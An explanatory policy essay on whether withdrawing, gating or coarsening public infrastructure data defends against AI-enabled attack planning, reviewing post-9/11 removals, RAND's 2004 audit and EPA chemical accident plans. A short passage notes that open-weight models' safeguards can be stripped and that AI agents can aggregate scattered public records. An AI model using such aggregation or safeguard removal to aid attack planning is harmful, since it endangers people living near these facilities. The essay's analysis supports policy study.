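# Restricting Public Infrastructure Information as a Defense Against AI-Enabled Attack Planning

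## What it means to restrict infrastructure information, and why AI has reopened the question

Infrastructure information means records that describe where a country's power grids, chemical plants, pipelines, dams and nuclear sites are, how they work and how safely they run. It includes maps, accident reports, inspection records, inventories of hazardous materials and the engineering documents that companies file with regulators. Governments publish much of it, so attackers can read it too. Since September 11, 2001, officials in the United States and elsewhere have withdrawn some of these records from public view or limited who may see them.

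Artificial intelligence has become a new argument for that policy. In 2026 the US Defense Department removed 25 years of unclassified weapons test reports from its public website. In a statement quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the department said adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into profiles of weaknesses in infrastructure and defenses. On its account, AI had made the reports' contents easier to combine. Critics cited in Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) see the removal as an effort to escape oversight.

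### Why the information is public

Some uses of this information protect people's physical safety. Emergency planners and fire crews need current data on the locations of structures and facilities before a flood, a leak or an attack. People who work, fish or live near a critical site need to know where it is so they can reach it or keep clear of it. Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) list these uses in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, a study of data tied to places on the earth's surface, and add that federal, state or local law often requires publication.

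Many of those laws rest on a "right to know" about nearby hazards, but the same information may also help attackers. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005), written for US agencies and other producers of maps, give the example of two facilities, one holding 50,000 pounds of a hazardous chemical and the other 20 pounds. The quantities might help an attacker choose between the facilities, but a family deciding where to live would also want to know them.

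Businesses also depend on the data. A company planning a wind farm needs to know where transmission lines run and whether they have room for more power, and electricity traders track which plants are out of service. The committee cited a 1998 estimate that geospatial data underpin half of US domestic economic activity. Researchers use the records to study how failures spread through a grid or which neighborhoods bear the most risk. Journalists use them to check whether an operator fixed what an inspector found, and citizens need them to take part in decisions about a new pipeline or plant.

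These users are scattered, and most are outside the agency that holds the data. The Federal Geographic Data Committee observed that outside users can gain more from a dataset than the organization that made it does. An agency that restricts its data may therefore feel little of the loss.

### Withdrawal, gating and coarsening

Withdrawal means taking information out of public access altogether, as several US agencies did with maps and geographic data after September 11. Gating limits access to people who show their identity, purpose or need, and who often must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The United States gates detailed data on its power grid and other energy systems under a category called Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). Coarsening means publishing a less detailed version, for example one without exact positions or with limited search. An agency with a database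 of stored chemicals could publish rounded quantities and leave out staff names and home addresses.

The choice among these methods determines who loses useful information. A coarsened map still shows residents that there is a plant nearby, but it may be useless to an engineer. Gated access gives the engineer the detail she needs, but a journalist can do little with a document that a signed agreement forbids her to publish. Withdrawal leaves both the engineer and the journalist without the information.

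The committee told data producers to consider coarsening first, to restrict access only where coarsening was not enough, and to use the least restriction that would keep an adversary out. The levels of access ranged from data open to any member of the public who gave a name, through data for other agencies and relief organizations, to data for police and emergency services only. A producer that coarsened a dataset was to repeat the whole test on the new version to check that the change had worked. The National Academies' *Geospatial Data Governance Policies and Procedures* (2025), a guide for airports, still presents the 2005 decision tree as a model.

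### What an attacker needs to know

Baker and colleagues at the research organization RAND distinguished two kinds of information an attacker needs, which public debate tends to treat as one. Target selection information helps an attacker choose a target and locate it. Attack planning information covers the target's layout, weaknesses and security, which the attacker needs to know to carry out the attack.

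Information for choosing a target is much easier to find than information for planning an attack on it. Maps, directories, company publications and the view from the road all help with target selection, and an attacker with many possible targets can use whatever is available. Planning requires reliable, recent details, which operators do not normally publish. Baker and colleagues described the attacker at this stage as facing relative "information scarcity", and thought that direct observation and people who know the type of facility would be more useful than public maps. The Federal Geographic Data Committee made a similar distinction. It worried about specific, timely information, so a daily inventory of hazardous material concerned it far more than a yearly average. It did not consider a facility's existence or general layout sensitive.

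Even information that is useful to an attacker may not be worth restricting if it isn't unique. Uniqueness is the degree to which information is unavailable from other sources or from looking at the site. The committee gives the example of police stations. Anyone can find one in a directory or by driving past, and people in trouble need to find them, so leaving them off an online map would hurt the public without hindering an attacker. When several organizations hold similar data, a restriction by one achieves little unless the others follow.

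The committee turned these ideas into a test with three conditions. Restriction is justified only if the data would help an attacker, if they are the only source of that help, and if the harm to security from publishing them outweighs the benefit to society. The test is demanding, and the committee noted that some organizations had cut off access without assessing the risk or the benefits.

### Aggregation and the AI agent

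The test examines datasets one at a time, so it can miss a danger that lies in no single dataset. Aggregation, also called the mosaic problem, means combining individually harmless items into a sensitive whole. In a 2005 law journal note, excerpted in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, the legal scholar David Pozen wrote that items of little or no use to their holder can become significant in combination, because together they reveal how they relate. Security agencies already knew of the idea. Williams, a US appeals judge, recalled in an opinion that a 1982 article by the director of the FBI described a test called "Operation Mosaic", which concerned seemingly innocuous material released under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records.

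Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, found the idea uncontroversial as a statement of fact. But people usually use it to argue for withholding records, and that argument has no natural stopping point, because any harmless record might be the missing piece of some picture and nobody can prove that it is not. Pozen accepted the theory as essentially valid but objected that US agencies were applying it in ways that no evidence could refute.

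AI affects the factual half of this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight, adapting as it works through a complex task, using tools, and taking actions such as creating files or working on the web. A search engine returns a list of pages for a person to open, read and compare. An agent can do that work itself, searching many sources and combining what it finds in documents and tables into one account with little effort. The tedium of collecting scattered public records used to give them some protection, which agents erode.

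Research on open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from public material, supports the general claim. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) cites a study in which chatbots sorted Twitter posts by whether they concerned a security threat and reached an F1 score of up to 0.94. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system raises false alarms or misses real cases. The same paper describes models that turn noisy sources into structured reports much faster than analysts could by hand, though it states that human oversight is still necessary. A survey, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), reports that GPT4All, a model that runs on an organization's own computers, scored 0.90 on a classification task, close behind a proprietary model. Results changed markedly when models had to pick out names and other entities.

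None of these tasks involved infrastructure, and some of the automated collection studies in the survey covered only English text on the ordinary web. The models are also several generations old, so the scores are better read as a lower bound on what an agent can do at the end of 2026 than as a measure of it.

An AI agent still cannot read what nobody has published. It saves an attacker some time in selecting targets, since information for that was already plentiful. We don't yet know whether combining many scattered records can produce attack planning information that none of them contains alone. If it can, reviewing one dataset at a time will miss the danger. The scarcity of such information that Baker and colleagues described in 2004 still protects the sites if combining records mostly fails to produce it. The Federal Geographic Data Committee recognized that combined data posed "special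 challenges", said that such products may or may not be sensitive, and advised producers to evaluate the combined product itself. That seems the right response to the mosaic argument as well. Someone with the authority to combine the records should do so and check whether the result is dangerous before a government removes them on the assumption that it would be.

### Acting on the information or on the model

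A government concerned about this risk can intervene in two places. An ecosystem-level restriction limits what information is public, through withdrawal, gating or coarsening. It applies to people searching in a library as well as to AI agents, and also to fire brigades and reporters unless someone makes an exception. A model-level safeguard leaves the records public, and the AI developer instead limits what its model will do or for whom, using measures such as refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, account monitoring or restricted access.

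Open-weight models, AI models whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, are the obvious difficulty for safeguards. Users can remove the safeguards far more easily than they could from a closed model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable models, depending on the ability. A refusal by a leading model may therefore delay someone by only a year or less, until an unsupervised model can do the same work. For reading and sorting public documents, which much older models did passably, there may be no delay at all.

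How much any of this matters depends on uplift, the ability a tool adds to what a person could do without it. Researchers measure it by giving the same task to people with an AI model and people with, say, only the internet, then comparing how they do. A model's uplift and a document's uniqueness are both measured against what an attacker could manage anyway, so a frightening demonstration of either proves very little without a baseline. The two also affect each other. Withdrawing documents reduces what a model can find, and therefore its uplift, while a better model makes scattered records more useful to an attacker and could justify restricting some that were harmless before.

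### Three questions for every case

Three questions apply to every restriction: what exactly the authorities restricted, what evidence there is that the risk of attack fell, and what the public lost in oversight, research, safety and commerce.

The second is the hardest, partly because serious attacks are rare. Suppose a country suffers one serious attack on its infrastructure every ten years on average, and that attacks occur independently. With no change of policy, 37 percent of decades would pass without an attack, compared with 61 percent if a new restriction halved the rate. A quiet decade could well occur in either case. It would take about thirty quiet years before luck alone became an implausible explanation, with a probability of 5 percent, and no government keeps its policies, enemies or infrastructure constant for that long.

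Secrecy makes it even harder to tell whether restrictions work. A plotter who gives up for lack of a map leaves no record, and the services that break up plots have good reasons not to publish what the plotters had read. Attackers can also change their plans. Baker and colleagues stressed that attackers have wide freedom to choose among targets and sources, so a restriction that protects one site may only move the attack to another.

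There is also no comparison group, because governments usually restrict a kind of record for the whole country at once. They often hire guards, build fences and expand surveillance at the same time, so nobody can tell which measure had an effect. The problem extends beyond infrastructure records. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) found little concrete evidence that most measures for hardening society against AI risks are effective.

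The available evidence is therefore indirect. An auditor can check whether withdrawn data were unique, a trial may reveal what an attacker used, and an uplift study can measure what a model adds under controlled conditions. Such evidence is better at ruling out a benefit than at establishing one. If anyone can see the withheld detail from a public road, its removal cannot have made the site much safer. Removing a unique detail may have helped, but the evidence usually can't show whether it did.

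The harm from restricting information is hard to value in money, as Baker and colleagues conceded, but it leaves more traces, such as a dead website, a refused records request, or a study that stops for lack of data. The people harmed rarely take part in an agency's decision. The Federal Geographic Data Committee warned that security advisers may overestimate the risk from geospatial data and are unlikely to consider the range of other sources. It advised agencies to consult known and potential users of the data as well, and left the decision to whoever had produced the data.

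## The withdrawals after September 11, 2001, and the RAND audit of them

Within weeks of the attacks, agencies across much of the US government were removing material from their websites. *Secrecy Foe Joins U.S. Move to Scrub Data on Web* (Wolf, 2001) reported that the Transportation Department's statistics bureau had closed its mapping databases to everyone except federal, state and local officials. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which made maps for the military, stopped selling maps of military installations and its most detailed maps of other places in the country, according to a news story in *October 2001 News* (FAS, 2001), a page kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigns against official secrecy. Agencies also withdrew chemical accident plans, the federal energy regulator's files on energy facilities, and many nuclear, pipeline and dam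 records. By the spring of 2002, agencies had removed thousands of web pages, according to *Making Sense of Information Restrictions After September 11* (Aftergood and Kelly, 2002).

Officials at three agencies said they had received no order from the White House to make the early removals. "This is something we're doing on our own," a spokesman for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Government Executive in *Agencies pull sensitive information from Web sites* (2001). The results were uneven. The commission took down its map of the country's reactors but left their names and addresses online, then closed its whole website on October 11. Parts of the site came back six days later, according to Nextgov's *Feds scrub sites to avoid aiding terrorists* (2001).

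OMB Watch, a group that monitored government openness, reported in its *Right-to-Know Update* that junior staff made the decisions in most agencies, usually on the principle of "better safe than sorry". It added that more than five months after the attacks, the government still had no official policy on what to remove or restore. Emails that OMB Watch obtained through a records request show that one Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) laboratory shut down all its websites on October 1, 2001, on its director's instruction, and then restored them gradually without any criterion. States acted in much the same way. Pennsylvania took down data that libraries, students and companies choosing a location had used heavily. Its technology office made the decision jointly with the FBI, the state police and the federal emergency agency, but the office's press secretary told the Reporters Committee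 for Freedom of the Press that it had "no formal process in place".

Some opponents of secrecy also thought certain material should come down. While some agencies were closing entire websites, the Federation of American Scientists removed about 200 of its roughly half a million pages, including some that showed the layout of intelligence facilities. Steven Aftergood, who ran its project on government secrecy, told Wolf that press freedom includes the freedom not to publish, and expected most of the pages to return.

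### The recall of a water-supply disc

One unusually well-documented withdrawal involved a CD-ROM about the areas from which large public water systems draw their water. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the government's earth science agency, had issued it in 1999. Of the 1,310 federal depository libraries, which hold government publications for anyone to read, 335 had chosen to take it.

On October 5, 2001, the USGS asked the Government Printing Office, which supplies these libraries, to have them destroy their copies of the CD-ROM. The Superintendent of Documents, who runs the library program, wrote to all 335 a week later. The office's *Statement on Request to Withdraw USGS Source-Water CD-ROM from Depository Libraries* (2002) explains that everything in the program remains federal property, so the government may ask for it back, and that the superintendent has no power to refuse an agency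 that wants a title withdrawn. When someone from the library community questioned the order, the USGS replied that its own committee on sensitive information had confirmed it. No body outside the USGS could therefore decide whether the disc should be destroyed.

The printing office had recalled only 20 of the 230,019 titles it had distributed in physical form since fiscal year 1995, most commonly because the contents were wrong or out of date. As of mid-January 2002, the water disc was the only title it had recalled since the attacks. This is hard to reconcile with Aftergood and Kelly's statement that agencies had withdrawn thousands of documents and technical reports from public libraries. They may have been referring to other collections, or to removals in the following weeks.

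USGS spokesman Butch Kinerney told a student reporter that the data had "a thousand legitimate uses" but that the agency did not want to offer them "on a silver platter" (The Badger Herald, 2002). He said that anyone who could prove a legitimate need would still get the information from the USGS, and that the agency hoped to reissue the disc. By his account, the agency was replacing open access with gated access, but its written instructions to staff were stricter. USGS's *Interim Guidance On Release of Sensitive Water Related Information* told employees not to give the specific locations of public drinking-water supplies to anyone outside the federal government except cooperating organizations, and to send everyone else to the local utility or water authority. A researcher comparing water systems across the country would therefore have had to ask each utility or authority separately.

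Librarians complied with the request. The University of Maryland destroyed its copy and said it would obey future requests. A librarian at the University of Arizona also destroyed a copy, but said she would consult the university's lawyers next time.

### From improvised removals to written rules

On March 19, 2002, six months after the attacks, White House chief of staff Andrew Card sent a memorandum telling every department to review how it protected information about weapons of mass destruction and other information that could harm homeland security, and to report back within 90 days. The attached guidance extended to "sensitive but unclassified" information. Agencies were to consider each case separately and weigh the need for protection against the benefits of exchanging scientific and technical information.

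Aftergood and Kelly objected that nobody had defined "sensitive". An agency may find a record sensitive because it would embarrass the agency or attract Congress's attention, and the memorandum gave outsiders no way to challenge that judgment. The phrase "sensitive but unclassified" was older than the attacks, and more agencies adopted it after 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls* points out that it had no definition in statute. Aftergood and Kelly wanted an appeals panel outside the agency that had withheld the record. They cited an existing panel for classified documents, which had ruled against its own member agencies in 80 percent of the cases it considered. The figure suggests that an agency and an outsider often disagree about the same document, but it doesn't mean that four in five refusals were wrong, because people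 presumably appeal the refusals that look weakest.

An agency can usually take a page off its website without citing any law, but it needs a legal ground to withhold a record that someone requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress created a new ground in November 2002 with the Critical Infrastructure Information Act, part of the law that set up the Department of Homeland Security. The act covers information about infrastructure security that companies give the department voluntarily and do not normally make public. The department may not release this information under the Freedom of Information Act, and state and local governments that receive it may not release it under their own disclosure laws. If a company submitted the information in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil suit without the company's consent. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without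 authority can go to prison for up to a year.

Companies own most US infrastructure, and Congress wanted them to report weaknesses without fear that rivals, plaintiffs or reporters would read about them. Critics feared that a company could keep damaging information secret by sending it to the department. The Act limits this somewhat, since it does not cover information an agency obtains independently, and a company cannot use it to escape a legal duty to report. The Act kept a class of new information from becoming public but, unlike the removals of 2001, withdrew nothing that was already public.

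Agencies also had a broader ground for withholding records until the Supreme Court rejected it. Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In 1981 an influential appeals court extended it to internal records whose release would help people get around the law, and after the attacks the Justice Department encouraged agencies to apply this reading to infrastructure information. Glen Milner, a Washington State resident, later requested safety data and maps for explosives stored at a Navy base near his home, and the Navy refused under Exemption 2. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), eight of the nine justices ruled against the Navy, holding that "personnel" refers to employment matters such as hiring, pay and discipline, so the exemption did not cover the explosives data and maps.

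Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted that the Navy might have good reason to keep the maps secret and said the government could protect such records in other ways, by classifying them, trying the exemption for law enforcement records, or asking Congress for a statute. FAS's *Protection of Unclassified Security-Related Information (CRS)* had noted in 2006 that several statutes already restricted particular kinds of unclassified security information. Before the end of 2011, Congress added one for the Defense Department's infrastructure security information. It required the secretary of defense to determine in writing that the public interest in disclosure did not outweigh the reasons for withholding. After *Milner*, an agency could withhold an unclassified map from a requester only if it found a provision that covered the map.

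### What an attacker would need

None of these rules gave officials a method for judging a particular dataset. In *Mapping the Risks*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) tried to supply one and also tested the federal government's published data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the renamed military mapping agency, commissioned the work from RAND, with the USGS as its partner. Both agencies publish maps and had restricted some, so they had an interest in the answer, though it isn't obvious which answer they would have preferred.

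The researchers split the problem into demand and supply. On the demand side, they devised hypothetical attacks on an infrastructure facility, a military installation and a crowded cultural site. They based the motives and methods on those of real groups, estimated the damage with the US military's own techniques, and asked what information each attack depended on. The public version of the study omits the details, so readers can follow the argument but cannot check the cases.

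The analysts sorted information by how much an attacker would need it. Information is critical if the attack could not go ahead without it, useful if it helps but is not essential, and otherwise nice to have. Very little turned out to be critical, because an attacker who lacks one detail can change the method, the part of the site, or the site itself. Attackers can also "satisfice", meaning that they accept a good enough result instead of seeking the best one, so hiding the ideal target may not stop them.

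In one exercise, the analysts varied how precisely the attacker knew the position of a representative infrastructure target. Even with errors typical of medium-resolution imagery, the estimated chance of destroying it on the first attempt stayed above 95 percent. Coarsening the coordinates of a large facility on a public map would therefore do little to protect it against that kind of attack, and it would inconvenience the map's other users.

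Access to a site mattered more than access to data about it. RAND divided sites into three groups: those anyone may enter, such as stations and bridges; those outsiders can see but not enter, such as most industrial plants; and a small number of government sites closed to both entry and view. Most critical sites in the United States belong to the first two groups, where an attacker can look for himself and see more recent information than any database contains. Published records matter more for the closed sites and for network weaknesses that are not visible from outside.

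The researchers concluded that changing the availability of geospatial information would probably have "only a minimal impact on the attacker's ability to strike", though it might have a slightly larger effect on how well an attack worked or which target it hit. They still wanted to protect a small class of details, such as unrepaired faults and expert assessments of a system's weaknesses, and to use secrecy to supplement guards, barriers and backup equipment.

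### What the agencies were publishing

On the supply side, a second group searched more than 5,000 federal websites, covering 69 agencies, in the spring and summer of 2002. It found 465 programs, offices and major initiatives, at 30 agencies and departments, that published geospatial information. From these it selected 629 datasets for closer study, deliberately choosing those most likely to be sensitive. If a source offered satellite pictures, for example, the researchers took the one with the highest resolution. They also searched more than 2,000 nonfederal websites and found over 300 alternative sources, run by companies, universities, state and local governments, campaign groups and hobbyists.

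The mapping specialists then reviewed the 629 datasets on their own and marked those that might help an attacker. Afterward they reviewed the datasets again with the analysts who had worked on the invented attacks. Finally the group rated how easily an attacker could get the same information elsewhere.

| Result | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant to the mapping specialists alone | 493 | 78.4% |
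| Potentially useful, once the attack analysts had joined the review | 36 | 5.7% |
| Both potentially useful and hard to obtain elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Critical to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The researchers rated another 205 datasets low because these had a small chance of adding to an attacker's general knowledge. When in doubt, they chose the higher rating, so the 36 probably include some false alarms.

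The fall from 493 to 36 is relevant to the removals of 2001 because most of the staff who made them were in the same position as the mapping specialists. They knew their data well but worked with no one who had studied what an attack would require. If they judged datasets as the specialists did, they would have flagged more than ten for every one that a joint review would still have flagged.

Most of the 36 then failed the uniqueness test because their information was also available elsewhere. RAND gave the example of a federal web page that listed an offshore oil platform's position, water depth and production. The position also appeared on county and state websites and on nautical charts, which must show it so that ships can avoid the platform. The more revealing details came from sources that security reviewers would be unlikely to consider, including a diving magazine, a geologists' tour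 and an episode of a television series. This was one of 11 case studies, and RAND reported finding unexpected sources in the others too.

The same test casts doubt on the recall of the water disc. RAND found that a few states were still publishing a drinking-water dataset that the USGS had withdrawn after the attacks. Federal libraries had destroyed their copies of the disc, and researchers had lost a convenient national source, but the recall provided less protection than intended.

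### Four out of thirty-nine

By the time the researchers finished, agencies had taken all four useful and unique datasets offline or put them behind a password. Two covered pipelines, one covered nuclear plants, and one covered dams. They were among 39 datasets in the sample that agencies had withdrawn since the attacks. None of the other 35 received more than a low rating for significance, the study's combined measure of usefulness and uniqueness.

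The agencies withdrew all four datasets that Baker and colleagues later rated medium, but they also withdrew 35 others. A medium rating meant only that someone should examine the dataset more closely, because limiting access to its sensitive parts might improve security. A high rating would have meant that some part of the dataset probably needed restricting. Baker and colleagues thought the other 35 removals may have been prudent in the aftermath of the attacks, but asked the agencies to consider restoring public access to all or part of the data.

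This supports a narrow restriction or, at most, a temporary broad one. An agency with no time and no method may reasonably take down too much for a few weeks, provided that it then sorts through what it removed, which most of the agencies did not do.

RAND also stated the finding more firmly in its announcement, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), than in the study itself. In the study, the researchers wrote that they could not conclude whether public federal data gave attackers any special benefit. They said only that sensitive material, if it existed, was not widely distributed and "may be scarce".

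### The three filters at work

Under the study's method, an official applies three filters in order: usefulness to an attacker, uniqueness, and the balance of benefits and costs to society. Information that fails either of the first two stays public, and the official does not need to apply the third.

Suppose a town's parks department publishes a spreadsheet of its picnic shelters, and someone wants to steal the folding chairs inside them. The spreadsheet lists each shelter's location, number of chairs, booking calendar, and the code for the lock on its storage cupboard. All four columns are useful to the thief. The location and the number of chairs help him choose a shelter, and the calendar and the code help him plan the theft. But anyone in the park can see the shelters and read the number of chairs on a sign, so those two columns are not unique and stay online. The calendar is unique,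 but residents need it to reserve a shelter and the worst likely outcome is some missing chairs, so it stays too. Only the caretaker needs the code, so the department can delete that column without inconveniencing the public and publish the rest.

An official who noticed the code but had no method to follow might well have taken down the whole spreadsheet. RAND cited older precedents for withholding only the sensitive details. The Census Bureau publishes aggregate figures to protect families' privacy, and mapmakers leave little-known caves off their maps.

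The third filter is the weakest part of the method. The researchers looked for a way to put a value on public access and found that no one had done the basic research. The closest they found was research on the returns from computer mapping systems. In 62 federal cases from the early 1990s, the savings on existing tasks were between 1.2 and 5.6 times the cost, not counting anything the systems made possible for the first time. Those figures cover only an agency's own use of its data and exclude the public's, so an official applying the third filter has to rely on judgment for most datasets.

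In interviews with federal, state and local officials, RAND found that people who worked with data generally wanted it public, while many security managers wanted to restrict as much as possible, even where this would not improve security. Some wanted restrictions because a dataset looked dangerous and its presence online might shake public confidence. The researchers warned that both sides had reason to exaggerate, and they wanted senior officials with no stake in the outcome to make the important decisions.

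The RAND researchers had also consulted the homeland security working group of the Federal Geographic Data Committee, and the committee's 2005 guidelines adopted RAND's three filters in the same order. The committee added a step before the filters, to check who had produced the data, and a step after them, to choose between coarsening the data and restricting access to it. An agency's mapping staff could work through the guidelines as a series of yes-or-no questions. The guidelines were advisory, and they took effect almost four years after most of the removals.

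### What the audit left out

To rate the datasets, the researchers discussed each one as a group, agreed on a rank and combined the ranks by a simple rule, which they called a rough estimate. They could not open three of the four datasets that mattered most, because the two on pipelines required passwords and no copy of the nuclear one was available to them. They rated all three cautiously from descriptions. A full inspection might have lowered any of these ratings, or conceivably raised them.

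The percentages also do not describe federal data as a whole. The researchers picked the datasets most likely to be sensitive rather than a random sample, so the share of sensitive datasets across the government was probably lower than in the sample. The sample could also be biased in the other direction, because the search began after the removals and may have missed dangerous datasets that were removed without leaving a copy or a good description.

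The larger gap is that the researchers judged datasets one at a time and excluded sensitive information that someone might create by combining sources. They conceded that an attacker might do this and learn more from the sources together than was apparent from each. The 629 datasets form 197,506 possible pairs and about 41 million possible groups of three. Nearly all of these would be useless to an attacker, as a crop map and a list of bank branches would be, but a few analysts could never have checked them by discussion. Because the study did not test combinations, its under-one-percent result is not evidence against the argument that AI makes harmless records dangerous when combined.

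Of the 70 datasets with low or medium significance, about 40 percent were what RAND called analytic tools, websites on which a user could search and compare many facilities at once. These websites made it easier to choose among targets because the data had already been combined. The researchers saw no compelling evidence that attackers try to find the best target, and they thought a user could reproduce most of these tools with some simple analysis of other sources. An AI agent can now do much of that analysis on request, so withdrawing such a tool while leaving its sources public would achieve even less today than it would have in 2004.

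The platform example shows another problem with using federal withdrawals to counter aggregation. Its most revealing details came from outside the government, where no agency could have removed them. Combining sources may well be dangerous, but a government that takes down its own maps removes only some of those sources, and in this case they were the least informative. The researchers did foresee one exception. They expected agencies and operators to add more and more detail about the inside of facilities to mapping databases, and thought that shielding this detail would be central to any effective information protection policy.

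The study is also older than the maps most people now use. Google Maps and Google Earth came out in 2005, and Google's street-level photographs followed in 2007. Many federal maps and aerial photographs that had few substitutes in 2003 now have several, which by the test of uniqueness strengthens the case for leaving them public. Google's imagery may also have made the attack planning information that the researchers described less scarce, since it shows the outside of many sites in detail, but it rarely shows internal layouts or security practices. To rely on the figure of under one percent today, a government would have to rate its data again, including the combinations that seem most likely to matter.

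## Chemical accident data: from reading rooms to a searchable website and back

RAND's audit left out combined data, but even before September 11 the US government had argued over the accident plans that chemical facilities file with the EPA. Any danger these plans posed came from combining them. Over 25 years the government has kept the plans on paper in reading rooms, put most of their contents on a searchable website, and then taken the website down.

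The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 require any site that holds more than a set amount of certain toxic or flammable substances to file a risk management plan with the EPA. The resulting Risk Management Program covered 11,510 facilities in 2023, including refineries, chemical plants, water utilities, food factories, paper mills and suppliers of farm chemicals. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the agency's latest proposal for changing the program, each plan includes the site's accident history, a hazard assessment, and measures for preventing and responding to a release.

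The hazard assessment includes an off-site consequence analysis, which covers the harm a chemical release could do beyond the company's fence. The company estimates how much would escape, including in the worst case, and how far the harm would reach. It then counts the people who live within that distance in any direction. If a toxic cloud could do harm up to three miles away and 1,000 people lived in each square mile, the circle around the plant would cover about 28 square miles and the company would report about 28,000 residents. A real cloud drifts downwind and would reach only some of them, so the figure is the number of people who might need a warning and is much higher than the likely number of casualties.

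### The 1999 law and the Justice Department's warning

In the 1990 law, Congress provided for the plans to be public. When the first plans came due in 1999, the dispute was over whether it was safe to post them on the internet. That year Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which restricted access to the off-site consequence analyses but not to the rest of each plan. The Justice Department was to assess the risk of posting the analyses online, and the EPA was to assess the benefits. Both reports are dated April 18, 2000.

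Bridget Bean and Trevar Kolodny, two former homeland security officials, quote the Justice Department's case at length in a comment on the 2026 proposal. They are visiting fellows at the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research group, but wrote in a personal capacity. The department argued that a terrorist who wanted the effect of a weapon of mass destruction might find it "relatively simple" to cause a chemical release instead. Almost half of the nearly 15,000 facilities that had filed analyses reported more than 1,000 people within the zone a toxic release could affect. The department added that domestic terrorist groups had planned such releases twice in the previous two years.

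The department worried that the internet would gather the analyses in one place, where a stranger could search them anonymously and choose targets. It did not think they would teach anyone a method, because instructions for misusing chemicals were already easy to find. This is the aggregation argument applied to target selection. Information for choosing a target is usually plentiful, but the department had found an exception. Anyone can see a chemical plant from the road without knowing how many people a release would endanger, and a national list of those figures would let readers rank the country's plants by potential harm.

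The EPA's assessment, by contrast, found that publishing the plans, including the analyses, would probably bring "a significant reduction in the number and severity" of accidental releases. Chernila and Pacenza (2026) report this finding in *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, a comment for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of academics and others who track federal environmental data. The agency expected companies to take more care if their neighbors could see the risks. It also noted that the public was unlikely to produce such analyses on its own. This supports publishing the analyses, but it also supports restricting them, since it suggests that an attacker without expertise could not easily produce them either.

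The two agencies had answered different questions, and the regulations issued in August 2000 tried to take both answers into account. The analyses went into federal reading rooms, where visitors could read paper copies but not duplicate them. Visitors could see the analyses for every facility whose danger zone reached into the emergency planning district where they lived or worked. For facilities elsewhere, the regulations set a limit of 10 a month, which EPA's 2026 proposal gives, apparently in error, as 10 a year. At 10 a month, one person would need 96 years to read the analyses for all 11,510 facilities, and a group of 50 would need almost two years.

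The EPA also built an online tool that told people whether an address lay inside any facility's zone. The tool did not reveal the chemical, the facility or the distance, according to *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026), which the environmental law group Earthjustice filed together with 11 community, health and environmental organizations.

The Justice Department feared a national list, so the rules of 2000 gave residents the local entries and made the full list very slow to rebuild. Few of the restrictions in the previous section targeted a stated danger so precisely.

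### Twenty years of paper

Chemical accident plans were among the records that disappeared from the web after September 11, and the EPA kept restricting the whole database although Congress had restricted only the off-site analyses. For about two decades, a resident who wanted to know a plant's accident history had to visit a reading room, find a state or local official with access, or file a Freedom of Information Act request. The EPA now concedes that even large states have few reading rooms, that the rooms are generally far from the communities at risk, and that they are an inefficient way to see information that Congress chose not to restrict.

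In theory, residents had another source. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 makes companies report their stocks of hazardous chemicals to state and local planning bodies, and anyone can ask the local emergency planning committee about a particular facility. The Heritage Foundation comment argues that Congress meant these committees to be the intermediary between companies and the public. But many of the committees barely exist. In a 2023 survey that EPA cites, states counted 2,554 active committees and about 1,236, roughly a third of the total, that were inactive or of unknown status.

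Texas closed off part of this route in 2014. In April 2013, a fire at a fertilizer business in the town of West set off an explosion that killed 15 people and injured more than 200, according to Mondaq's *EPA Sends Facility Safety Rule To OMB, Schedules Promulgation For December* (2016). Most of the dead were firefighters and others who had come to help. Reporters then asked the state health department what other sites were storing. The department had released such inventories before, but the office of Greg Abbott, then the state's attorney general, decided that the department could withhold them under a state law meant to keep dangerous information from terrorists. Abbott said residents could still ask the companies.

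That answer works only for residents who already know which companies to ask. The explosion had shown that hazardous chemicals could be stored at an ordinary-looking business that outsiders paid little attention to. Abbott's ruling let fire departments keep their access to the inventories, so it mainly hurt people who lived near the sites and reporters who were trying to compare sites across the state.

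West is an awkward case for both sides, because it may not have been an accident. *EPA Releases Final RMP Amendments*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes the fire as "now known as caused by arson" and adds that the warehouse operated largely outside the Risk Management Program. If someone did set the fire, a deliberate act had the consequences that the Justice Department had feared. Either way, the people who most needed to know about the chemicals were the firefighters.

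### From company requests to a public website

The explosion prompted President Obama to order a review of chemical safety rules, and in January 2017 the EPA adopted new ones. They would have let anyone request hazard information from a facility and receive it within 45 days. According to the EPA's page on the history of the rules, *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*, the agency paused the key provisions and most never took effect. The Trump administration rescinded the disclosure requirement in December 2019.

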